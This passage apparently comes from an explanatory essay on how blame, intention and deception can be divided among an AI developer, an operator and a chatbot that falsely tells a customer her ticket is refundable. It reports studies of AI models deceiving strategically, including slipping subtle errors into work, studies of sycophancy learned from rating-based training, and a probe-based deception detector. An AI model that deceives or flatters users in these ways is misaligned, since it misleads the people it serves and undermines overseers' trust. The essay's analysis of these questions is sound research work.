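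The simulations of Triantafyllou and colleagues show the same trade-offs. In one, two agents steer a single piece across a grid of 64 squares, some of which carry heavy penalties. The first agent chooses the moves, and the second can override them at a small penalty, much like a person supervising an automated system. The second agent plans its interventions using an estimate of how often the first follows the best route. The pair does best when this estimate is correct. The supervisor received the least blame when its estimate was correct under average participation, but not under the Shapley value or the Banzhaf index.

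In another experiment, four agents moved along a graph and earned a reward at each step if enough of them chose a particular action, but none ever did. When no agent could fix this alone, every agent received 0 blame, as the fishermen did, under a method that blames agents only for what they could have improved by themselves. The Shapley value always assigned the full amount of blame. Average participation assigned less as more agents had to change together, so it is weakest where coordination matters most. Triantafyllou and colleagues warn that under-blaming can encourage bad behaviour, and conclude that no single method is best.

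All of these methods base blame only on results. Triantafyllou and colleagues give the example of a driver who runs a stop sign and hits another car. Nothing he could have done differently would have prevented the collision, but the other driver would probably have avoided it by speeding. A measure based on results therefore assigns more blame to the driver who obeyed the law.

The Shapley value can also be used more narrowly, to divide among agents the effect that one decision has through their later actions. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic et al., 2024) simulates a clinician and an AI treating a patient with sepsis. The treatment fails, but it would have had an 82% chance of succeeding if the clinician had overridden the AI's recommendation at step 10. About 46% of the override's effect comes from how the clinician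 and the AI would have acted afterwards, and the Shapley value divides this share between them. The other 54% comes from changes in the patient's condition. In a long chat, an operator's instruction could likewise cause much of its harm through what the model writes several turns later.

Developers of systems that combine several language models now face the same problem of dividing blame. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) estimates each agent's contribution by removing an agent and replaying the conversation up to the point where that agent first spoke. From then on, the remaining agents write new messages, and neutral text replaces the removed agent's messages. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) also uses Shapley values, because in existing methods a language model reads the record and picks the culprit, often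 mistaking symptoms for causes.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) presents a benchmark that assigns each failure to the earliest step at which it became inevitable, rather than dividing the blame. If a later component had the job of catching the mistake, the failure is assigned to that component instead. In the refund example, with the training first and the instruction second, this rule would hold the developer responsible in the either-enough case and the operator responsible in the both-needed case. If the AI had the job of checking its answers against the fare rules, it would be responsible in both cases. The rule is useful for deciding what to repair, but it assigns no blame to anyone else who contributed.

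### Agents who can lower their own score

Blaming agents for particular events, instead of their average performance, again requires a definition of an actual cause. It also lets agents influence their own scores. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) studies agents who each see only part of the situation. An agent's information state is whatever it bases its next decision on.

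In one of their examples, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water. His policy is to poison it whenever it isn't already poisoned, so he poisons it at the first chance and leaves it alone at the second. The first act is a cause of the death only if we hold fixed that he leaves the water alone at the second chance. Under Alechina, Halpern and Logan's score for agents, this makes his degree of responsibility 1/2. If he had planned to use only the first chance, it would be 1, so the score assigns less responsibility to the more determined killer.

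An operator could do the same by adding a script that promises a refund whenever the instruction fails to produce one. Triantafyllou and colleagues prevent this by not counting an agent's own fixed actions, which returns the assassin's score to 1. The change does not affect backups that someone else supplies, so the developer's trained tendency would still lower the operator's score in the override case.

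They also change the definition of a cause. Suppose a bodyguard can put an antidote in either the victim's water or his wine. He chooses the water, and the assassin, who is watching, poisons the wine. Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of the death, because the victim would have lived if the antidote had been in the wine and the assassin had still poisoned the wine. But the assassin would have poisoned the water instead. A developer would be in the bodyguard's position if the operator tested each new model and wrote whatever instruction made it promise refunds.

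Under the new definition, an action can be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information when taking it in the imagined alternative. The cause and the other changed actions together must also contain nothing unnecessary. The assassin's choice of drink is enough to explain the death, so the definition excludes the bodyguard's choice.

To see how much this matters, Triantafyllou and colleagues simulated a card game between two teams of two. In each round, every player plays one card, and the team with the higher total wins a prize card. The players on one team followed simple rules, such as matching the value of the prize where possible. For each hand size from four to eight cards, the researchers took 50 games that this team failed to win and looked for the plays that had caused the failure.

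With six cards each, the two players made twelve plays in a game. In at least half of these games, the modified Halpern–Pearl definition wrongly treated two or more plays as part of a cause, and the but-for test three or more, because the player would have had different information in the imagined alternative. When the causes were corrected, the largest total change in the two players' degrees of responsibility was between 50% and 112%, depending on how the scores were calculated, though most games changed less. Chockler and Halpern's measure was the most sensitive to the information requirement, but removing superfluous causes changed its scores in only one of the 250 games.

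That measure uses only the cause that gives an agent its highest score. Triantafyllou and colleagues also tried averaging over all the causes, to reflect how many ways an agent could have changed the result. In a five-card game that ended 0–0, they found 19 sets of minimal changes that would have won it. One player could have won by playing any of three other cards in the first round, and the other by playing either of two. As the scores took more of this detail into account, most of the responsibility moved from the player with two options to the player with three.

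Finding all of these causes takes a lot of computation. In *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) estimate that exhaustively searching a single ten-card game of Euchre can take more than 10 billion steps. Their method, which concentrates on promising combinations of changes, always found the exact degrees of responsibility within 420,000 steps.

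More computation does not help when the context is unknown. In the card games, the context includes the random factors behind the opponents' plays. When Triantafyllou and Radanovic had to infer these from the record of play, they averaged the scores over ten plausible contexts. More than three quarters of the runs came within 0.25 of the correct scores, but many would have stayed wrong no matter how long the search ran. A chatbot's random choice of words causes the same problem. Unless someone recorded the random draws behind the false answer, an investigator can only estimate what the model would have written under a different instruction.

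## Intention to cause the false belief

Whether an operator deceived a customer depends on what it was trying to achieve, but none of the scores so far depends on why anyone acted. An operator that wanted its customers to misunderstand the refund rules can get the same score as one that never thought about refunds.

### Misleading and deceiving

One dictionary definition of deceiving is causing someone to believe what is false. *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objects that this is too broad. A white object that looks red in a certain light would count as deceiving people. So would Steffi, who tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and leaves him expecting one on C. S. Lewis. Some philosophers accept that deception can be accidental, but many reserve the word for intentional cases and use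 "mislead" for the rest. On the traditional definition, a deceiver intentionally causes a false belief and knows or believes that it is false.

Philosophers dispute the last requirement. Suppose Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe, but convinces Gertrude that it is, and it turns out to be dangerous. He seems to have deceived her, although he didn't think his claim was false. A weaker version of the definition therefore requires only that the deceiver does not believe the claim is true.

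A deceiver doesn't have to say anything false. For example, someone who wants to catch a thief can pack a bag so that the thief thinks they are going on holiday. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) reports that a deceptive game character relied on misdirection rather than fabrication 95.8% of the time, so checking its statements for falsehoods would have missed most of the deception.

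### Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test asks whether an agent would still have had a reason to act if the outcome had already been settled. Formally, an agent that does *a* intends to affect the variables in O if some set O′ that includes O meets two conditions:

- EU(*a*) ≤ max EU(*a*′ with O′ fixed at the values *a* would give it), where the maximum is over the alternatives *a*′ in a reference set.
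- No smaller set than O′ meets the first condition.

EU is the agent's expected utility, given its own beliefs. The reference set contains the alternatives we compare with *a*, and may contain only one, such as doing nothing. The second condition, minimality, excludes side effects from what the agent intends.

In their example, Louis plants a bomb where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, is having lunch with Sibella. Leaving aside the risk of prison, Louis gains 100 if Rufus dies and nothing from Sibella's death. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would get 100 without planting the bomb and would have no reason to plant it, so he intends to affect whether Rufus dies. If only Sibella's death were settled, not planting the bomb would give him 0, so he would still plant it. Fixing both deaths would also remove his reason, but the set containing both isn't minimal,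 because fixing Rufus's death is enough.

Now suppose Louis gains 50 from each death. If just one death is fixed to happen whatever he does, he gets 50 by doing nothing and 100 by planting the bomb, so he still has a reason to plant it. Only fixing both deaths removes that reason, so he intends to affect both. This is why the definition allows O′ to be larger than O.

An agent intends an outcome, such as Rufus's death, if it intends to affect the relevant variable (here, whether Rufus dies), considers that outcome possible, and would do no better with any other possible outcome. A surgeon who performs a dangerous cancer operation intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient's death.

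### Two operators

Suppose an operator pays 1 to write a reassuring instruction and gains 10 from a booking that the customer makes only because of her false belief. Without the instruction, the customer would get the right answer. Writing it gives the operator 9. A neutral instruction would normally give the operator 0, but would give it 10 if the customer's false belief were held fixed. Since 10 is at least 9, the operator intends to affect her belief. It also intends the false belief, because that is the better outcome for it.

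Another operator writes the same instruction because it wants short answers, which save it 3 in staff time. It gains nothing from the false belief. If we hold the belief fixed, a neutral instruction still gives the operator 0, which is less than 3, so the operator intends only the short answers and not the false belief.

The result for the operator that wants bookings also depends on p, the probability it assigns to the model being prone to please. In the both-needed case, the instruction is worth 10p − 1, so the operator has a reason to write it only if p is above 0.1. In the either-enough case, the instruction is worth 9 and a neutral one is worth 10p, so the operator intends the false belief only if p is below 0.9. Above that, it would do better not to write the instruction, because it expects the training to mislead customers without it.

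These calculations assume that the operator maximises its utility. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) relaxes this assumption by measuring intention in degrees, so an agent can still show intention if its behaviour is only close to the best way of reaching a goal. An agent may fall short of the best way because its training ended early, it was balancing several goals, or its model of the world was wrong.

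In *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, Ashton (2021) raises another problem with the test: it requires utilities for situations that may make no sense. If someone bombs his own plane for the insurance, for example, the test requires the value he would place on a payout if the plane had never exploded. Similarly, the figure of 10 assumes that the operator would be just as happy with a customer who somehow thinks her ticket is refundable after the chatbot has told her it isn't.

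### Foreseen side effects

Ashton's bomber doesn't want the passengers to die, and on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test he doesn't intend their deaths. But he knows they will die if the bomb explodes. English law calls this oblique intent, which can be enough for murder. Ashton counts a side effect as obliquely intended if its probability exceeds a high threshold, either given the action or given that the action achieves its purpose. The second condition covers a bomber whose device has only a 1.5% chance of exploding, since the passengers are certain to die if his plan succeeds.

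The operator that wants short answers can obliquely intend the false belief in the same way. In the either-enough case, its instruction is certain to mislead the customer. In the both-needed case, it may think the model has only a 0.2 chance of being prone to please. But if the answers get shorter only when the chatbot wrongly promises a refund instead of explaining the rules, the customer is certain to be misled whenever the plan works. If the operator knows this, it is hardly innocent, even though it did not aim to mislead her.

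### A definition of deception

Francis Ward and colleagues built a definition of deception on a test of this kind in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). As Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it, S deceives T about a claim if:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes the claim, and it is false.
3. S does not believe the claim.

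Under a behavioural definition of belief, an agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the claim was false. The customer therefore believes that her ticket is refundable if she books as she would have after reading in the fare rules that it was, but would have acted differently after reading that it was not. If she would have done the same either way, she is not deceived under this definition, even if she later expects her money back.

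In the worked example, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It gains 2 if its opponent does not attack, and a weak signaller gains another 1 by retreating. The opponent attacks only if the signaller retreats, so a weak signaller gets 2 by defending and 1 by retreating. If the opponent's decision not to attack were already fixed, retreating would give it 3, so it defends in order to prevent an attack. The other two conditions also hold. The opponent falsely believes that the signaller is strong, and the signaller does not believe this itself, because it would defend whether it was strong or weak.

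Starace and colleagues adapt the third condition for algorithms by requiring that the algorithm would behave differently if the claim were true. Read literally, this excludes the weak signaller, which would also defend if it were strong, and a chatbot that promises refunds on every ticket to win bookings. The original condition handles both cases better.

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) refine Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention, objecting that it requires an intended outcome to be the best one possible. Suppose a recommender system shows addictive videos to keep a user watching, and the user sometimes falls asleep with the app on, which is the best result for the system but one the videos don't cause. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that the system intends the user to "watch" while asleep, but not while awake. Ward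 and colleagues instead hold an outcome fixed only in the contexts where doing so is needed to remove the agent's reason for acting. They prove that, under this definition, an agent's decision is an actual cause, in the agent's own causal model, of everything the agent intentionally causes.

This has an awkward result in the either-enough case. The training would have misled the customer anyway, so even an operator that gains 10 from her belief does not intentionally cause it here. The same is true of a developer that hoped to mislead her. If both companies set out to deceive her, each would be excused because of the other, as under blameworthiness. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test depends only on what the operator expected beforehand, so the operator still has the intention if p is below 0.9. It seems better to judge intention by those expectations and use a separate definition of cause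 to decide who caused the belief.

### Who deceived the customer?

In the both-needed case, the operator that wants bookings meets all three conditions by acting through the model. It knows its own fare rules, so it does not believe that the ticket is refundable, and it wrote the instruction to get bookings from customers who believe it is. This holds even though the instruction only mentions reassurance. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) compares a model in this position to a person who reads out a misleading script and may deceive the listener, although the strategy came from the script.

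Suppose the developer earns a commission of 4 on each booking that depends on a false belief, and making the model prone to please costs it 1 per booking. This training earns it 3 per booking. If the false beliefs were held fixed, honest training would earn it 4, so it intends the false beliefs. Like Michael with the bridge, the developer has no opinion about this customer's ticket, so it deceives her under Ward and colleagues' third condition but not under the traditional definition. A developer that trains its model to please because users give it higher ratings in all kinds of conversations would still want those ratings if this customer's belief were fixed, so it does not intend to mislead her.

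The model may intend to cause the false belief even if neither company told it to. Starace and colleagues cite tests in which models from five families deceived people strategically, for example by slipping subtle errors into their work, although nobody had trained or told them to deceive. A chatbot with the goal of winning bookings might likewise find that false promises win them. Testing for this intention requires knowing what the chatbot would have done if the outcome had been guaranteed whatever it did, and that depends on whether the chatbot has anything like a utility function.

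Ward and colleagues try to avoid that question by looking only at behaviour. They told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already said "banana", but kept hinting if the user had said "apple". By their definition, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana".

The method can give the wrong result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. The mention of C-4 probably made it recognise the text or give more weight to avoiding harm, but the method would imply that it had intended to teach him. Telling a chatbot that the customer already thinks her ticket is refundable could similarly prompt it to check the rules. It might be better to tell it that she has already booked, and see whether it still gives the false answer. Even so, *Difficulties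 with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that it is hard to tell whether such a change has altered a model's beliefs or made it play a role.

The model's beliefs are a further difficulty. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) reserves "deception" for agents that mislead others while privately holding accurate beliefs, a stricter requirement than Ward and colleagues' third condition. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) represents an AI's beliefs as a causal model, but acknowledges that no theory of belief is generally accepted.

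Shkolnikov is sceptical for other reasons. A program could flip one coin to decide whether to announce that it will trade on inside information, and another to decide whether to announce that it will admit doing so. A quarter of its announcements would look like plans to deceive, although nothing in the program favours deception. In experiments with two families of open-weight models, Shkolnikov found that some deceptive-looking behaviour arose without a deceptive mechanism, but also that what the recipient knew could affect a model's preference for deceiving.

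Shkolnikov also argues that a goal given to a model in a prompt is not the model's own. That matters for dividing blame, but it does not necessarily settle whether the model deceived anyone. Shkolnikov's definition of deceit allows the goal to come from outside the model, and Ward and colleagues' three conditions do not mention where it comes from. If an operator tells a chatbot to win bookings and the chatbot chooses to make false promises to do so, it could be a deceiver even if the operator never wanted it to lie.

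Sometimes nobody intends the false belief. Suppose the developer wanted good ratings, the operator wanted short answers and did not foresee the false ones, and the model produced whatever sounded helpful. All three would have acted the same way if the customer had been certain to form the false belief whatever they did, so she was misled without anyone deceiving her. *The Polite Liar* (2025) applies the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea of bullshit, speech produced without concern for the truth, to systems rewarded for sounding convincing, and calls the result "bullshit without bullshitter".

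*AI Deception* (2025) proposes a definition under which some of these cases would include a deceiver. It doesn't require intention, only that a signal systematically causes false beliefs that change people's actions in the signaller's favour. This is useful for detecting harmful systems, because no one has to establish a model's intentions. But it would treat a company that profits from a mistake it never noticed the same way as one that planned it.

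### Blame without a deceiver

The scores from earlier sections still apply when nobody intended the false belief. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat praise differently, giving an agent none for a good outcome it did not intend.

How much blame remains depends on what each company knew or should have known. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) calls an agent reckless if it knows of a risk and does not take adequate precautions, and negligent if it is unaware of a risk it should have known about. It adds that developers have a duty to test their systems extensively before deployment. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) similarly calls it reckless to use a system despite clear evidence that it is unreliable. The operator would be reckless if it had ignored complaints about false refund promises, and negligent if it had never checked the chatbot's answers. The same standard applies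 to the developer's testing. If both companies had checked carefully and found nothing, they would still have caused the false belief, but would deserve little or no blame for it.

Blameworthiness can't replace a test of intention, because it can rank the two operators in the wrong order. Suppose each operator's instruction is certain to mislead the customer, a neutral one would not, and N = 20. If lost bookings count as a cost, a neutral instruction costs the operator that wants bookings an extra 9, so its blameworthiness is 0.55. The operator that wants short answers had no wish to mislead anyone, but a neutral instruction costs it only an extra 3, so its blameworthiness is higher, at 0.85.

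### Does the reference set decide the verdict?

One could object that the modeller, by choosing the reference set, also chooses who intended what. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that this choice can change which outcomes count as intended. A philanthropist who values schools and clinics equally picks a programme that supports 5 schools and 4 clinics over one that supports 2 schools and 5 clinics. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, he intends to support both schools and clinics. If it also contains the other programme, he intends to support only the schools, because he would switch to that programme if the 5 schools were supported whichever option he chose.

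The same thing can happen to an operator with mixed motives. Suppose its reassuring instruction is worth 10 to it, 6 from the false belief and 4 from short answers. It could instead have written a neutral instruction, worth 0, or had the chatbot give a long and equally false sales pitch, worth 6. The table shows the most the operator could get from an alternative when different variables are held fixed.

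| Reference set | Belief fixed | Short answers fixed | Both fixed | What it intends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral instruction | 6 | 4 | 10 | both |
| Neutral instruction and sales pitch | 6 | 10 | 10 | short answers only |

If a sales pitch would also mislead the customer, the operator no longer intends to mislead her. She would form the false belief anyway, so we only need to explain why the operator preferred short answers.

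Here the sales pitch should be left out, because to find out whether the operator deceived the customer, we need to know why it misled her instead of informing her, not why it chose one way of misleading her over another. We should therefore compare what it did with honest alternatives. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the reference set may include what society considers the moral choice, and Sahbane and colleagues start their automatic check for deception from a reference policy known to be safe. The modeller still has some discretion, because an operator may have several honest alternatives with different side benefits, and the choice among them can matter, as it did for the philanthropist. But an operator cannot escape the charge of deception by pointing to other lies it could have told.

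## Whether the AI can be one of the parties

Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility applies to any event, so the chatbot's false statement gets a score even if the chatbot is not an agent. Degree of blame applies only to something that could have acted differently and had beliefs about the effects of its actions. Intention also requires a utility function, as does blameworthiness when it includes cost.

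Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expected AI systems to need a way to evaluate moral responsibility. Beckers wanted a definition that such systems could use in their own decisions, so his conditions require only a minimal notion of agency. That makes it easier for a chatbot to qualify as a responsible party, but someone still has to find values for the definition's inputs.

### Alternatives, beliefs and utilities

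Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner set free will aside and assume that agents always have choices. They count an action as intended only if at least one other action was possible, so a person with epilepsy does not intend a seizure. Whether someone acting with a gun to his head meets this condition depends on whether the modeller counts refusing as a possible action.

A language model meets this condition easily, because it usually picks each word partly at random, so the same chatbot might give the next customer the correct answer. A coin also meets it, since it can land two ways. A better test is whether the chatbot's answer changes when its information does. If it calls some tickets refundable and others non-refundable according to the fare rules in its prompt, it has alternatives in a sense that a coin does not. If it calls every ticket refundable whatever the rules, it is more like the brochure,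 whose text is fixed.

Beliefs are harder to establish, because the chatbot's statement to the customer is poor evidence of them. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave models a reason to make a false statement, such as a job promoting a company, and separately asked them about the same fact without that pressure. If the two answers conflicted, the researchers counted the one given under pressure as a lie. Larger models had more accurate beliefs, but they were no more honest.

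An investigator could try this on the refund chatbot by removing the reassuring instruction, leaving the fare rules in place and asking about the ticket many times. If it answers "non-refundable" 95% of the time, 0.95 is a reasonable estimate of r, its credence that the ticket is non-refundable, and so of its degree of blame. In the either-enough case, removing the instruction wouldn't be sufficient, because the trained tendency would still produce the falsehood. The question also must not hint at which answer would please. As with the tests of intention, changing the prompt may change the model's beliefs.

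In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai, Heimersheim and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activations. It caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses in their tests while flagging 1% of ordinary ones, but they thought this too unreliable for a robust defence. Such a classifier could help to separate an honest error from a knowing falsehood. It would not supply r, because it detects signs of deception and does not estimate the probability that a particular ticket is non-refundable.

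Utilities are the weakest input. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin, Tamirisa and colleagues, 2025) asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and fitted a utility function to their choices. The fit was better for larger models. However, *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that the preferences models express can change with the format of the question. Even stable choices between hypothetical outcomes wouldn't show how much a chatbot "minds" disappointing a customer. One could instead vary what the customer stands to lose and see when the chatbot stops giving the false answer. That would give an exchange rate between her loss and her disappointment, but not a unit for comparing either with the balance parameter N.

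So a current AI model plausibly has alternatives, and investigators can estimate some of its beliefs. For now, though, the modeller mostly invents any figure for its costs.

### How training can lower the model's score

Even if all the inputs were known, there would be a problem with where they come from.

1. The scores take an agent's beliefs and utilities as given.
2. The developer's training shapes the model's beliefs and utilities.
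3. A model scores lower if it thinks harm is less likely, or if the better alternative is costlier for it.
4. The developer can therefore lower the model's score by training it, without making any customer safer.

Suppose declining to answer would have cut the chance of the customer's false belief by 0.9. If declining has no cost to the model, the model's blameworthiness is 0.9. If training has instead given disappointing a user a cost of 80, and N = 100, its blameworthiness is 0.9 × 20/100 = 0.18. The false answer and its effect on the customer are the same, but the score is a fifth as high because the developer trained the model to give more weight to pleasing people. If training had also lowered the model's own estimate of the reduction to 0.1, the score would be 0.02.

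Training can remove intention too. Suppose the chatbot knows the fare rules and values a pleased customer at 80, and the customer is pleased because she falsely believes her ticket is refundable. If we hold her belief fixed, the chatbot gets 80 without saying anything false, so by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test it intends the belief. If training instead taught it to value agreeable answers for their own sake, then with her belief held fixed it gets 80 for the false answer and 0 for declining. By the same test, this chatbot does not intend to mislead her, although she could not distinguish it from the first.

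The second premise is most open to doubt, since developers have only rough control over what their models believe or prefer. But the argument requires neither precise control nor a scheming developer. Training on human ratings can make a model sycophantic even if nobody intended it, and the model's score still falls. Mazeika and colleagues also deliberately changed a model's measured preferences by training it to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly.

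Lowering an AI's degree of blame through its beliefs looks less realistic than lowering it through its utilities. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that after training on human feedback, a model's claims were less consistent with its own multiple-choice answers about the same facts. If that is typical, a chatbot trained to please may keep a high r while saying the opposite, so its degree of blame would stay high.

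A model doesn't choose its training, but people don't choose their upbringing either, and we still judge them by the values it gave them. However, parents are rarely defendants in the same case as their children, whereas the developer that shaped the model's values is one of the parties whose blame is in question.

Training that lowers the model's score doesn't lower the developer's own, but the developer may still gain from it if the judge scores each party separately. The blame removed from the model then goes to nobody, and when both companies score 0 because each was certain of the other, the model's 0.18 is the only blame left. If the judge instead divides a group's blame among its members, the developer loses. In the earlier either-enough calculation with the AI counted, raising the AI's cost of declining from 5 to 80 would raise each company's share from 0.133 to 0.333.

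### Judging the model by a standard

Beckers avoids part of the problem because his degree of responsibility doesn't use utilities. The drop in probability is 0.9 whether the model's disutility from disappointing a user is 0 or 80, so training its preferences doesn't change its degree of responsibility, though training its beliefs still would.

Beckers's condition on control, which an AI meets whenever its program runs correctly, raises a different difficulty. We can tell whether a program ran correctly if somebody wrote it to a specification, but nobody specified which words a language model should produce in reply to this customer. If "correct" means only that the computer carried out the calculations in the trained network, every answer qualifies, including the most sycophantic. If it means that the model behaved as the developer wanted, a false answer that violates the developer's rules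 is a malfunction, and the model isn't responsible for it. The first reading suits Beckers's purpose better, because under the second, bad training would exempt a model from responsibility.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let the judge use the probabilities that an agent should have had. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin require this for AI systems. They object to earlier measures that rely on real-world probabilities, because they think a trustworthy system should meet a higher standard of knowledge.

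The framework represents a decision system as a structural causal model in which a policy turns the available information into a decision. Changing the policy counts as an action, and the new policy is compared with a reference policy. For an AI that refers uncertain cases to a person, the reference policy is that the person decides every case.

They then classify an individual error as inevitable if the person would have made it too, and avoidable otherwise. The table shows who is responsible for each kind and how many of each they found in their pneumonia study.

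| Kind of error | Who is responsible | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Inevitable, AI referred the case | the person who decided | 2 |
| Inevitable, AI decided alone | the AI and the designer of the referral mechanism | 83 |
| Avoidable, AI decided alone | the AI and the designer of the referral mechanism | 73 |

The AI and the designer are responsible for 156 of the 158 errors, although the classifier that stood in for a doctor would have made more than half of these too. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin take the 83 as a sign that the AI was overconfident.

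In their other study, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin used letters by eighth-grade students about the effects of computers on society. Two people had graded each letter from 1 to 6, and the final grade was normally the sum. The researchers replaced one of the graders with GPT-4. The new totals scored 0.478 for agreement with the true grades, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, so the researchers put the system's blameworthiness at 1 − 0.478 = 0.522. Because the true grades come from human graders, every disagreement counts against the AI, even if GPT-4 judged the letter better. Their definition of blameworthiness also calls for the probability of a bad outcome, which an agreement score does not measure.

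In the refund example, the framework would compare the chatbot's answer with what the operator's staff would have said. If the chatbot answered alone and was wrong, the chatbot and whoever designed its hand-over to staff are responsible, whether or not the staff knew the fare rules. If the chatbot handed the question over and the staff got it wrong, the staff are responsible.

Under this standard, training can't excuse the model by changing its beliefs, because its actual credence no longer matters. The framework also defines cost as the cost of making a decision, such as a reviewer's time, so a trained dislike of disappointing people need not count. If handing the customer to staff has an actual cost of 5, the model's blameworthiness is 0.9 × 95/100 = 0.855, whatever preferences it learned in training.

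| Way of scoring the model | Honesty costs it nothing | Disappointing a user costs it 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Blameworthiness, using its own utilities | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Blameworthiness, using a standard cost of 5 | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| Beckers's degree, drop in probability only | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The drawback is that the second row no longer describes the model. Anything that produced the same sentence in the same circumstances would get 0.855, including a program that picks answers at random. We accept standards of this kind for people because we assume that most of them could have met the standard, and we make exceptions for those who couldn't, such as the small child with the gun. Whether a chatbot could have met it depends on its training, so the original problem remains, now as a question about which excuses to allow. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin don't have to answer that question, because they name both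 the AI and the designer for all 156 errors and never divide responsibility between them.

### Leaving the score with people

The philosopher Deborah Johnson argued in 2006 that computer systems matter morally because designers and users act through them. She held that the systems are not moral agents, however, because they have no mental states of their own that could give rise to an intention to act. On this view, the chatbot's statement remains in the causal model as an intermediate cause of the harm, but only the developer's training and the operator's instruction are actions that someone can be blamed for.

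The central difficulty then disappears, since the model has no score to lower. Setting the model's penalty for disappointment at 80 becomes one of the developer's actions, and we can ask how much it raised the chance of a false belief. Evidence about the model's beliefs is still useful. If the chatbot internally represents the ticket as non-refundable but says the opposite, that points to the training or the instruction. If it never read the fare rules, the evidence points to whoever should have supplied them.

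Treating the model as a mechanism leaves no one to blame in some cases. If both companies score 0 for blameworthiness, removing the chatbot from the list of parties removes the only score above 0. Avoiding this requires a measure under which companies can't excuse each other, such as Beckers's or a division of the group's blame. With either measure, leaving the chatbot out seems the better choice for current systems, because a court or an auditor can at least investigate the inputs to the measures for people.

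### The responsibility gap

In a 2004 paper, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines would create cases in which nobody is responsible. We hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour when they can control and predict it. If a machine keeps learning, neither its manufacturer nor its operator can control or predict its behaviour, and the machine itself isn't a suitable target for blame. Matthias called this a responsibility gap, and thought society would have to either give up such machines or accept the gap.

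In terms of degree of blame, Matthias claims that the developer assigns the harmful outcome a probability close to 0, and that nobody is at fault for this. Critics reply that developers can often predict the kind of harm, even if they can't predict the particular instance. A company that releases a system knowing it to be unpredictable has also made a choice, and can be held responsible for it. Matthias's defenders can reply that blame for taking a risk is weaker than blame for the harm itself. That is right, but the developer then still has some degree of blame, where Matthias saw none. For chatbots, his premise is also weaker than it was in 2004, because developers can now estimate rates of misbehaviour before release.

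Daniel Tigard went further in a 2021 paper and denied that there is a gap. He argued that holding someone responsible can mean several things, such as demanding an explanation or imposing a sanction, and that our practices are flexible enough to find a suitable target. Beckers allows for something similar when he notes that some responsibility does not depend on causation. A captain, for example, is responsible for everything that happens on the ship. A travel company could likewise be responsible for whatever its website tells customers, but that would be a decision about the company's role, and no causal model could establish it.

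The gap between the two companies in the either-enough case comes instead from their certainty about each other. Better prediction would narrow Matthias's gap but widen this one.

### Agents whose values someone else designed

Even if future models clearly had beliefs and preferences, the developer would have given them their values. Some philosophers think this alone would excuse the models.

Derk Pereboom describes four versions of a story in which Professor Plum kills a man for selfish reasons. In the first, neuroscientists control Plum's reasoning from moment to moment. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly. In the third, his family and community trained him to do so. In the fourth, he grew up normally in a world where earlier events determine everything. In all four versions, Plum acts on his own desires and can respond to reasons. Pereboom thinks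 that Plum is clearly not responsible in the first version and that no difference between one version and the next affects his responsibility, so he isn't responsible in the fourth either.

A trained model resembles Plum in the second or third version. But a developer can't use the argument to excuse only its model, because if Pereboom is right and our world is like the fourth version, the developer's staff don't deserve blame either. He still accepts forward-looking responses, such as protecting others and reforming the offender. For a chatbot, those would be taking it offline and retraining it.

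Michael McKenna answers by starting from the fourth version, in which Plum seems responsible. If no step between the versions makes a difference, Plum is responsible in the first as well. People who find that unacceptable need to say which step matters. Momentary control is a natural candidate, because a Plum controlled from moment to moment has no settled character for his act to express. If that is the step that matters, a model would be excused for a sentence the operator dictated, but it would remain open whether it is excused for a trained habit.

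In Alfred Mele's version, a goddess called Diana wants an event to happen in thirty years. She uses her knowledge of the laws of nature and the state of the world to assemble a fertilised egg that will grow into Ernie, who will bring the event about after deliberating in the ordinary way. Many people feel that Ernie isn't responsible. Yet he seems no different from anyone else whose actions follow from how the world was before their birth. Mele presents the argument without endorsing its conclusion.

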